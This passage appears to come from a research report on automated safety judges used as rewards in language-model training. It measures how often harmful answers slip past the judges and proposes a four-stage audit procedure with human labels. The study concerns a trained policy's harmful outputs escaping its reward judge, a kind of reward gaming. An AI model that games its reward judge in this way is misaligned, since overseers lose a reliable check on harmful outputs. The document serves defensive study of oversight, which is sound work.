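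But the two annotators also disagreed about these answers. They agreed on 85% of the 193 answers they both judged, but because most answers were harmless, they would have agreed on about 81% by chance. Their Cohen's kappa was only 0.21. They did not both label any of the ten misses harmful, and where they disagreed, the final label followed one designated annotator. The frontier judges may have applied the same standard as the other annotator. These ten misses are therefore weak evidence of a shared blind spot, and the 30 misses on WildGuardTest are probably better evidence.

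Qwen3Guard also seems to have overstated how many of the passed answers were harmful, by a factor of seven to nine. Of the 18 confidently passed answers it had labelled unsafe, only two were harmful according to the final labels. Including those it had labelled controversial, 8 of 60 were harmful. The true amount after training was therefore probably far below the percentages in the table.

Qwen3Guard also missed some harm. The annotators read 83 answers that weren't refusals and that both Jev and Qwen3Guard had passed, and two received a final label of harmful. Adjusting for how common such answers were, about 0.1% of all the answers that both judges passed were harmful. In the same runs, Qwen3Guard labelled about 1% of all answers to harmful requests as unsafe confident misses. Roughly a ninth of those, or about 0.1% of all answers to harmful requests, were actually harmful. Qwen3Guard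 may therefore have missed about as much of the harm that Jev passed as it correctly identified, although each estimate rests on only two harmful answers.

The human labels also can't confirm that passed harm fell. In one of the two runs, the share of answers Qwen3Guard flagged dropped from 1.69% to 1.04%. But if the proportion of flagged answers that were truly harmful grew by more than about 1.6 times during training, passed harm actually rose. The annotators read no answers from the early steps, so nobody knows whether that proportion changed.

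### Checking a judge before and during training

The researchers turned their experience into a four-stage check. They set the rule for choosing the confidence threshold in advance but based the other criteria on this study's results, so the study does not independently test the whole procedure. The last column of the table lists possible ways to adapt each stage to a judge that developers keep retraining.

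| Stage | Procedure | What it can detect | If the judge is being retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Fix the question, then choose the lowest threshold at which confident verdicts on 100 labelled answers are at least 95% accurate | Unreliable confidence | Check the threshold after every update, using newly labelled answers |
| Offline tests | Compare the judge with human labels, other judges and its previous version | The direction of its errors, and errors it shares with other judges | Add answers from the current policy |
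| During training | Track the amount and share of passed harm with two reference judges | Concentration or escape, if a reference judge recognises the harm | Score the same saved answers with the old and new versions |
| Human audit | Have people label late answers, including many that the judge confidently passed | Misses shared by all the judges, and counts that a reference judge has inflated | Repeat after several updates, including early ones |

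In the third stage, a significant fall in the amount of passed harm counts as a pass, even if its share rises. A significant rise counts as escape, and the developer should then change the judge or the form of the reward. If the change is not significant, or if the second reference judge finds a significant rise, the decision depends on the human audit.

Repeating the offline tests is cheap when a vendor updates a judge. Rescoring 4,324 labelled answers with a new version of TypeSafe's Jev cost $0.14. The two versions agreed on at least 98% of answers in each dataset, and the new one had 29 confident misses on WildGuardTest, compared with 30 for the old one. But unlike a co-trained judge, the new version was not trained on this policy's answers.

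When a judge is retrained during policy training, it can pass more harmful answers even if the policy has improved. Suppose the judge confidently passes 5 harmful answers out of 1,000 early in training, and a retrained version passes 10 out of 1,000 later. If the old version would have passed only 3 of the later harmful answers, the policy now writes fewer harmful answers that the old judge misses, but retraining has made the judge miss more. If the old version would have passed 12, the policy now writes more harmful answers that the old judge misses, and retraining has slightly reduced the number that pass. Developers can tell these cases apart only if they save earlier versions of the judge and have both versions score the same answers.

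Frequent updates also make small labelled sets less useful. The threshold rule would have lowered the required confidence from 93% to 86% for the new version of Jev because of one or two of the 100 labelled answers. The researchers kept the old threshold, which still met the accuracy requirement. A developer who chose a new threshold after every update would mostly be reacting to noise, and would need a larger labelled set to detect a real change.

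Both reward judges in the study were pointwise (they scored one answer at a time) and stayed fixed throughout each run, so the results do not show how a pairwise or co-trained judge would behave. With a pairwise judge, developers would also need to set a safety threshold before they could count confident misses.
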